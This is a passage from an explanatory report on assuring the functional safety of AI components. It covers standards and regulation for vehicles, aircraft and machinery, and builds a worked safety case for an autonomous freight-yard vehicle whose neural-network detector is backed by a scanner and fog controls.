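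None of these parts is at the other levels, but further uses of AI for the vehicle could be. A network that warned of dirt on the scanner's window would be at A2. A language model that wrote the scanner's braking code would be at B1, and one that only suggested test cases for it would be at B2. A network that read trailer number plates on a separate computer, with no connection to the vehicle's controls, would be at level D.

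The network's own level is debatable. Level C fits because the network changes how often the scanner has to act, but ISO and IEC describe level C as including AI that provides extra risk reduction and whose failure is not critical to the acceptable level of risk. In the earlier example, the network and the scanner together allowed one collision in about 137 years. If the network detected nobody, the scanner alone would allow one every 50 days. An operator who needs the lower collision rate is relying on the network for most of the safety, so an assessor could reasonably demand the evidence expected at A1.

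Moving the network to level D would be hard, because engineers would have to show that the vehicle was safe enough however the network behaved. By the same calculation, keeping the rate at one collision in 137 years without relying on the network would require a scanner that failed no more than once in 10 million encounters.

This matters most for class III, which is accepted only at level D. Engineers with a class III component can keep it from affecting safety, replace it with a technique they can verify, or narrow its task until they can find enough methods to put it in class II. The last two options leave them without a class III component. The grid therefore leads engineers towards system-level measures where technique-specific controls are inadequate.

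It also gives them a reason to claim level D too readily. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes AI that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown system uses conventional logic, and the paper places the AI at level D because the AI is not part of the shutdown function. But if a wrong prediction reassured the operators, they might respond late to a leak, and the shutdown system would have to act more often. Such indirect effects define level C, where a class III model would have no accepted route. Level D would be justified only if the shutdown system made the plant safe enough whatever the operators did.

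For class II, the grid has the same entry from A1 to C, an "appropriate set of requirements", which engineers have to work out for each application. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements of its own.

Its intended successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is supposed to set requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, those in Part 1 are for use alongside existing functional safety standards. They cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI, and AI that helps to design safety functions. BSI, the British standards body, reports that experts from the AI and functional safety committees are writing the series together. BSI also says that the series applies to all AI technologies unless it specifies otherwise, with extra detail on machine learning.

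The series was still unfinished in late 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC TS 22440-3, which gives application examples, closed on 11 April 2026, and in October the hydrogen paper described the standard as under development. For now, an engineer with a class II component outside a specialised industry has general guidance and a good deal of discretion.

### Road vehicles

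Carmakers have more specific guidance. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a type of document it can issue before a full standard. Much of it concerns machine learning, though it is not restricted to particular AI methods or vehicle functions. It includes a method for deriving requirements for models trained on labelled examples, a life cycle for datasets, and an analysis of where the older standard ISO 26262 falls short for machine learning.

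ISO/PAS 8800 extends two vehicle safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI. It leaves out hazard analysis, which engineers carry out under those two standards because it concerns the whole vehicle. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera circuit, and ISO 21448 covers functions that are inadequate even when nothing has broken, such as a camera that cannot recognise people at dusk.

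*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes how the standards work together. Engineers divide the vehicle's safety requirements among its systems and assign some to the AI system. If the AI system cannot meet a requirement, they may have to revise the design of the surrounding system. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists other sources of the AI system's requirements, including the range of expected inputs, safety analyses of the AI system, and weaknesses found during operation. The paper applies the method to software that detects whether an automated vehicle is still within its operating conditions.

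ISO/PAS 8800 does not use the classes and levels of TR 5469, though ISO states that its guidance corresponds to levels A1, A2 and C. It gives no fixed list of controls for each technique. ISO considered detailed requirements impossible because uses of AI vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project needs its own argument that the AI is safe enough. This avoids incomplete lists, but two companies could build the same detector and choose different controls. Nolte and colleagues add that the specification requires a traceable link from the vehicle's safety to the AI's requirements but gives no specific method for establishing it.

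### Aircraft

European aviation guidance also bases its requirements on both technique and role. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into three levels: assisting people, working in a team with them, and advanced automation. Its March 2024 guidance covers machine learning at the first two levels. The requirements include learning assurance, a process for checking the data, the training and the resulting model. Learning assurance is specific to machine learning, and how much of it applies depends partly on the application's role and on how serious a failure would be. In November 2025 EASA proposed formal specifications based on this work.

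A separate industry standard is meant to give manufacturers a way to develop such products and get them certified. Existing aviation standards depend on developers tracing each piece of software to a requirement, which nobody can do for the weights of a large network. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) listed the new standard as AS6983, alongside a working group at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. The standard later became ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its drafts focus on systems that finish learning before the aircraft flies.

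The AI Act affects aircraft only indirectly. Articles 2 and 3 of Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amend the EU's aviation and machinery laws. When the Commission writes aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account, but the existing aviation authorities stay in charge and the regulation sets no deadline.

### Machinery

The yard vehicle is a machine, so the most relevant law is the EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which is due to replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. Most of the regulation applies whatever technique a machine uses, but one rule applies specifically to machine learning. A notified body has to assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function.

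The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term most naturally describes a component that keeps changing after sale, which would exclude a network whose weights stay fixed. But someone could argue that it also covers any behaviour a program acquired through training.

This reading affects who must assess a machine and whether the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the yard vehicle's scanner with a network that triggers the brakes, and fixes its weights before sale. If the network counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to assess it. That also makes it high-risk under the AI Act, because AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product needs such an independent assessment. If the network does not count, the manufacturer may be able to assess it alone and avoid the high-risk requirements, unless the machine needs independent assessment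 for another reason. The broader reading protects people better, because a safety function that fails when it has not learned to recognise someone is dangerous whether or not its weights can still change.

The regulation requires several measures for control systems with self-evolving behaviour, whatever technique they use. The machine must stay within its defined task and area of movement, people must be able to correct it at any time, and it must record data on safety-related decisions. An engineer could meet the first requirement with a fence or a speed limiter that passes the swap test.

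The Omnibus then stopped most of the AI Act's high-risk duties from applying directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the Act.

Trade unions objected. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, the driver has to stop the vehicle, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the model caused the failure. They argue that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't replace a missing one, and that workers need a guarantee that the Commission won't weaken the requirements when it transfers them.

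The change creates a smaller gap than they suggest. The Act's duties for AI in other regulated products also will not apply until 2 August 2028, so machinery falls behind only if the Commission misses its deadline. The Machinery Regulation's recording requirement would help with the forklift, at least if its AI counts as self-evolving. Their concern about the content is better founded. The Commission must "reflect" the relevant requirements and provide a consistent level of protection, which leaves it room to decide how much of the Act's detail on data, records and human oversight to keep.

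## Combining the two in one safety argument

Laws and standards leave engineers to work out how a tolerable number of collisions becomes a limit on the errors of one neural network. Engineers set out their answer in an assurance case, also called a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An assurance case can combine system-level measures with technique-specific controls in six steps:

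1. Find the hazards of the whole system.
2. Set a tolerable rate for each hazardous event.
3. Divide that rate among the components and guards, in requirements that don't mention the technique.
4. Work out which failures the guards would miss, and choose technique-specific controls for those.
5. Assess the whole system again, including any risks that the new controls create.
6. Monitor the system in use, and go back to an earlier step if an assumption proves wrong.

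Two methods from the University of York cover most of these steps. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) applies to a whole autonomous system. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) applies to a single component that uses machine learning.

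Setting the tolerable rate is a judgement about values as well as engineering. SACE cites a UK Law Commission consultation on whether a self-driving car should be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer than the average driver. No option got majority support. The engineers who accept a risk are rarely the people exposed to it, so SACE requires them to document their reasons. For the yard vehicle, suppose the operator and the workers agree on one collision per million hours, or one in about 114 years of continuous operation.

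Guards come before technique-specific controls in this procedure because they are more likely to keep working when the technique changes. Monitoring comes last, but engineers have to plan it early because collisions at the target rate are too rare to give much warning. A fleet of 100 vehicles running day and night would have one about every 14 months. In clear air, however, the scanner should have to stop a vehicle about 1.2 times a day across the fleet because the network missed someone. If that number doubled, the engineers would notice within a few weeks.

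### What passes between the levels

The people responsible for the whole vehicle and those responsible for the network have to exchange three kinds of information.

One is the operating conditions. If the vehicle may work in fog with visibility as low as 30 m, the network's developers need training and test images of fog that thick. If they then find that the network fails at dusk, the operator has to add lighting or stop the vehicle earlier in the day. The system must also detect when it is leaving its operating conditions. SACE gives the example of a car that cannot measure rainfall intensity directly and uses the speed of its automatic wipers instead.

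The safety argument also needs the network's uncertainty estimates to be well calibrated. A network can be well calibrated on average but badly calibrated in fog, so its developers have to report calibration separately for each operating condition that matters. Otherwise, the collision rate that engineers calculate from the network's confidence may be far too low.

The third is a measure of error weighted by consequences. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, weight each possible error by how often the input occurs in use. Engineers can add the probability that the error leads to harm:

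risk = Σ_x O(x) · e(x) · c(x)

Here O(x) is the probability of meeting input x, e(x) is 1 if the network gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, and c(x) is the probability that the rest of the system fails to prevent harm. In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues justify such weights by pointing out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than misreading it as 70 mph.

For the yard vehicle, c(x) is the probability that the scanner also misses the person. This probability is 30% in fog and 0.1% in clear air, so a miss in fog is 300 times as dangerous as a miss in clear air.

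Suppose the engineers can replace the network with one that misses 2% of people in fog instead of 5%, but 0.1% in clear air instead of 0.05%. The average miss rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, so the new network would look worse in an ordinary comparison of accuracy. But with the same scanner, collisions would fall from about 150 to 61 per million hours.

### Repairing the yard vehicle

The vehicle starts with about 150 collisions per million hours, because the network and the scanner both perform badly in fog. Encounters in clear air contribute about 0.5 of these. To reach the target of 1, the engineers have to reduce collisions in fog to about 0.5 as well. New controls must therefore stop the vehicle in 99.7% of the fog cases in which the network and the scanner would both miss the person.

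The engineers begin with a system-level measure, a separate visibility sensor that measures how much light the air scatters and stops the vehicle in thick fog. Suppose it catches 90% of the dangerous cases. They then add a technique-specific control, a detector that reads the network's activations and stops the vehicle when the input looks unfamiliar. Suppose it catches 99% of the cases the sensor misses.

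| Controls added | Collisions in fog, per million hours | Collisions in clear air | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 0.5 | 150.5 |
| Visibility sensor | 150 × 0.10 = 15 | 0.5 | 15.5 |
| Unfamiliar-input detector | 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 150 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

Neither control is enough alone, and 99% is an ambitious figure for the detector. Fog may be easier to detect than a strange object because it changes the whole image. The engineers would still have to measure the detector's rate in the yard.

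#### Testing the independence assumption

If the visibility sensor missed every case the detector missed, the total would be 2.0. To meet the target, the sensor has to catch at least two-thirds of the cases the detector misses.

Patchy fog could prevent this. If a bank of fog surrounds a person but the air near the vehicle is clear, the sensor has little to measure and most of the image looks normal. Suppose 5% of the dangerous cases are like this, and the detector misses 15% of them and the sensor misses 80%. Their average miss rates across all dangerous cases could still be 1% and 10%, but the share that both miss would be about 0.6% instead of 0.1%. The total would be 1.4 collisions per million hours, above the target.

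The engineers therefore have to test both controls on the same cases. For 95% confidence that the target is met, they would need about 890 dangerous fog cases with no double miss. Only 1.5% of encounters in fog are dangerous in this sense, so they would have to stage about 59,000 encounters, using dummies instead of people. Even if the misses are independent, they would probably see at least one double miss in 890 cases and need to test more. Creating patchy fog would reveal a shared weakness much sooner, although it would not directly measure the average rate.

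#### Counting false stops

Suppose the detector stops the vehicle unnecessarily twice an hour, for 30 seconds each time, and the sensor does so once every ten hours, for five minutes. Together, these stops waste 1.5 minutes an hour, or 2.5% of working time. Standing still in real fog takes up about another 1%.

The detector accounts for most of the false stops. With the visibility sensor already in place, it prevents about 15 more collisions per million hours and causes 2 million false stops, or about 135,000 for each collision prevented. An operator might accept this if each stop only delays a trailer. But staff who see a vehicle stop for no reason all day may be tempted to switch the detector off.

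False stops can also cause accidents, since a shutdown in the wrong situation can be dangerous, as Adler and Klaes point out. For example, a forklift following closely might hit the yard vehicle. The repaired vehicle's collision rate is only 0.35 per million hours below its target, and it makes 2.1 million false stops in that time. If more than about one false stop in 6 million injured somebody, the vehicle would miss the target. Slowing to a crawl might be safer than stopping, but the engineers would have to show that the vehicle could crawl safely in fog.

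### AMLAS, SACE and the BIG argument

SACE starts from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its life, and divides it into operation inside and outside the stated operating conditions. It has eight stages:

1. Define the operating conditions.
2. Identify hazardous scenarios.
3. Specify how the system must behave to stay safe.
4. Turn that behaviour into requirements.
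5. Justify the design.
6. Look for dangerous failures that the design introduces.
7. Plan for operation outside the stated conditions.
8. Verify the system.

Engineers repeat the stages for requirements, design, failures and verification at each level, from the vehicle down towards its components. They can look for failures by going through a list of guide words. For the yard vehicle's network, "less" could mean a missed person, "more" could mean a phantom person and a false stop, and "erroneous but credible" could mean a person placed 5 m too far away.

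In the seventh stage, engineers have to consider whether the vehicle could recognise the edge of its operating conditions too late, by mistake or not at all, both when fog arrives and when it clears. Drifting fog could make the vehicle stop and start repeatedly, so SACE suggests a minimum time before the system treats conditions as normal again. It also warns against relying on a quick handover to a person, since drivers have taken around 35 seconds to steer an autonomous car steadily after taking control.

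When SACE reaches a component that uses machine learning, engineers can continue with AMLAS. Its six stages cover the component's role, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. AMLAS shows how a requirement on a car becomes a requirement on a network. For example, the car's object detector must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 m away. For the network, this becomes a limit on the size of the boxes it draws, and then measurable targets, such as placing a feature within 5 pixels and detecting people with an accuracy of at least 0.93. The engineers have to justify each translation. The 0.93 figure is only an illustration, but it shows why, since a network that missed 7% of pedestrians would be acceptable only if other parts of the car detected nearly all the ones it missed.

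The two arguments join at the safety requirements that the system's engineers give the component. The AMLAS argument is meant to establish that the component meets these requirements. It assumes that they are correct, and the SACE argument has to justify that assumption. If the yard vehicle's engineers divided the collision rate wrongly, the vehicle would be unsafe even if the network's safety case were valid in every detail. AMLAS also requires a log of the wrong outputs that engineers expect from the component, and the system's design has to keep those outputs from causing harm.

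SACE covers safety work only up to deployment, so the monitoring in step 6 needs other guidance. AMLAS is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stop learning, so it doesn't cover the Kalman filter or the planner's rules. Adler and Klaes describe a more general way to join safety cases, in which each component guarantees something as long as certain demands are met. For example, an infrared camera may guarantee that it detects workers if their clothes don't hide their body heat. The yard's Kalman filter could guarantee a position error below 2 m if the detections have no constant bias. An engineer can check that something else in the system meets each demand, whatever techniques the components use.

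AMLAS also takes a lot of work. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies it to a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system and reports 34 items of evidence for that one component.

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Safe AI and autonomous systems methodologies* lists a later York method, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, alongside AMLAS and SACE. It places the technical arguments within a wider safety case that also covers ethical questions and general-purpose AI. That makes it a better fit for the freight yard's office agent, whose underlying model has many uses besides booking docks, though every claim in the wider argument still needs evidence.

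Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also deal with general-purpose models in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. They explain that a conventional safety case starts from a specification, whereas developers often discover what a large model can do only after training it, and may have no agreed right answer to test against. They provide reusable templates for these situations, including one that compares an AI system with the process it would replace, and apply their approach to a system for evaluating government tenders. Such a comparison is practical, but the claim that the new system is no worse is weak if nobody measured how safe the old process was.

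### An applied case: a motor without a position sensor

Engineers at the chipmaker Infineon and the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems have traced a requirement from a system down to a neural network. *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes an electric motor whose controller needs the angle of the rotor, the part that turns. The network estimates the angle from currents and voltages, which saves the cost of a physical sensor.

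The engineers began with the motor's speed, which was allowed to be wrong by at most 2% and for no longer than 10 milliseconds. They simulated the motor with errors added to the angle to find how large an error it could tolerate, and chose a limit of 3 degrees in either direction. They then disturbed the network's inputs in seven ways, based partly on the specifications of real current sensors. The network passed a test if at least 95% of its estimates stayed within that limit.

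The network passed for five kinds of disturbance, including random noise and brief loss of the signal. A constant offset in the measurements or a time shift could cause larger errors. The engineers also set a limit of 1 degree for errors from converting the network to run on a chip, and the converted network was well within that limit.

This is a good example of information passing between levels, because the 3-degree limit came from the motor's behaviour and not from whatever accuracy the network happened to achieve. But the case left several things unproved:

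- The engineers used a test motor in a controlled setting, not a car.
- The constant angle errors they reported as tolerable ranged from −10 to −5 degrees, so this result does not show what an error of +3 degrees would do.
- The 95% criterion allows one estimate in 20 to exceed the limit. Isolated errors may be harmless, but a run of them could disturb the speed for more than 10 milliseconds, and the percentage does not distinguish between the two.
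- They tried four detectors for unfamiliar input, and none worked for every kind of disturbance. For the offset, even the best was inadequate.

Scholz and colleagues conclude that such detectors may not be enough, and recommend combining them with checks elsewhere in the system.

### Weak links

A joint argument can look thorough and still depend on one poorly supported number. The yard vehicle's argument depends on at least six numbers. If the engineers are 95% confident in each of six, their confidence that all six are right could be as low as 70%.

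They can find the weakest parts of the argument by changing one number at a time. The last column gives the highest value each number can take with the repaired vehicle still meeting its target, assuming the others are correct and the two fog controls miss independently.

| Assumption | Value used | Highest acceptable value |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters that happen in fog | 1% | 3.4% |
| People the network misses in fog | 5% | 16% |
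| People the network misses in clear air | 0.05% | 0.085% |
| Of those, people the scanner also misses | 0.1% | 0.17% |
| Dangerous fog cases the visibility sensor misses | 10% | 33% |
| Dangerous fog cases the detector misses | 1% | 3.3% |

The smallest margins are now in clear air, although the engineers have worked only on fog. The scanner's miss rate in clear air is the hardest to test, because it can be measured only on people the network has missed. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.17% would take about 1,800 such people. The network misses one person in 2,000, so the engineers would need about 3.5 million encounters, or four years of records from 100 vehicles.

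The argument for that number therefore has to come mainly from the scanner's design, such as the height of its beam and the shapes it can't detect. A safety case that presented all six numbers the same way would hide this dependence.

### Measures that do not connect

A more basic objection is that error rates at the two levels may have no known relation. Zhao and colleagues consider how to divide a reliability target between two channels an open problem, because a hard case is likely to make both fail. Nolte and colleagues note that researchers are still working out how to measure the safety of a whole automated vehicle, so even the starting point may be uncertain.

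In an example from AMLAS, a network has to be 80% accurate on individual images, and the car decides whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority is right 94% of the time. If the network always gets all five right or all five wrong, the majority is right 80% of the time. The accuracy on single images doesn't determine which case is closer to the truth.

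The objection is correct about many published accuracy figures, but engineers can sometimes overcome it. They can measure misses per encounter instead of per image, as in the yard vehicle's calculation, or simulate the whole system with realistic errors, as Scholz and colleagues did for the motor. Both approaches work best for a narrow task with a measurable outcome, and no comparable calculation exists for a language model that gives legal advice.

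### What survives a change of technique

Replacing a model can invalidate much of a safety case, and Lee and colleagues point out that many applications depend on a model that another company can update without notice. The freight yard's office could reduce this risk by asking its supplier for a fixed version and repeating its tests before moving to a new one.

If the yard vehicle's engineers replaced the neural network with another technique, or even with a different network, the evidence would fare as follows:

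| Evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis and tolerable rate | valid if the new component does the same job |
| Requirements given to the component | valid if the rest of the design stays the same |
| Labelled test images | usable if nobody trained the new component on them, but they may not cover its particular weaknesses |
| Miss rates and calibration | invalid |
| Catch rate of the unfamiliar-input detector | invalid |
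| Scanner's range and record of hardware faults | valid |
| Scanner's miss rate for people the network misses | needs measuring again |
| Visibility sensor's accuracy in measuring fog | valid |
| Visibility sensor's share of dangerous cases caught | needs measuring again |
| Collision record in use | describes the old vehicle |

The scanner passes the swap test, but some of the evidence about it no longer applies once the network is replaced, because the cases the scanner has to catch depend on the network's mistakes. Suppose a new network misses only 0.03% of people in clear air instead of 0.05%, but one in ten of those it misses is lying on the ground, below the scanner's beam. The vehicle would then hit about 30 people per million hours instead of 0.65, even though the network is more accurate and the scanner is unchanged.

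AMLAS allows for such changes by initially keeping a component's requirements independent of the technique, and by requiring engineers to repeat the deployment stage after every update. Hawkins and colleagues expected its parts on requirements and data to be particularly useful for reinforcement learning too. But other techniques still need their own methods, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate version called AMLAS-RL.

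Engineers can collect some of the new evidence before the new network takes control. In what AMLAS calls a shadow deployment, the new network processes the same images as the old one but does not affect the vehicle. With 100 vehicles, a few weeks would be enough to estimate how many people the new network misses in clear air. Confirming that the scanner catches nearly all of those people would again take years, so the engineers would have to check, for each miss, whether the scanner could have detected that person.

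Experience with the old network cannot fill the gap. Zhao and colleagues combine evidence from development with a record of use, and make the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with both. But the basic calculation requires a constant failure rate, so the system and its surroundings must stay the same. When evidence is insufficient, they suggest restricting how the system operates and relaxing the restrictions as confidence grows. After a change of network, the yard vehicle could start at a lower speed, in clear weather and on routes where few people walk.
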